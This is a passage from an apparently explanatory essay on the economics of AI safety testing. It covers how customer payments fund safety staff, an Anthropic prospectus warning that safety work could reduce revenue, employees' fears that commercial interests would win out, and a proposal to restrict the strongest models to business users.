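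Customers also pay for the staff who run the tests. Suppose Corvane spends 2 per cent of its revenue on safety. A hospital group that pays Corvane $2 million a year then funds about $40,000 of safety work. It funds the same amount whether it sends 200 questions or none, so this funding gives buyers no reason to ask for anything. Some of the remaining money pays to train more capable models, which will need harder tests.

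Concern for revenue can also discourage testing. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its safety measures could slow it down relative to competitors and reduce its revenue, according to Tech Trenches. This had already happened with Mythos, whereas many of the risks companies list in a prospectus are remote. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that in November some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios they feared executives would put commercial interests ahead of safety. Anthropic replied that it might hold back releases even at a commercial cost.

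The same report describes the idea that developers could limit their strongest models to business, scientific and mathematical uses instead of releasing them to everyone. A few hundred companies would then be the main outsiders with any experience of how those models behave, and developers would find it much harder to ignore what those companies asked for.
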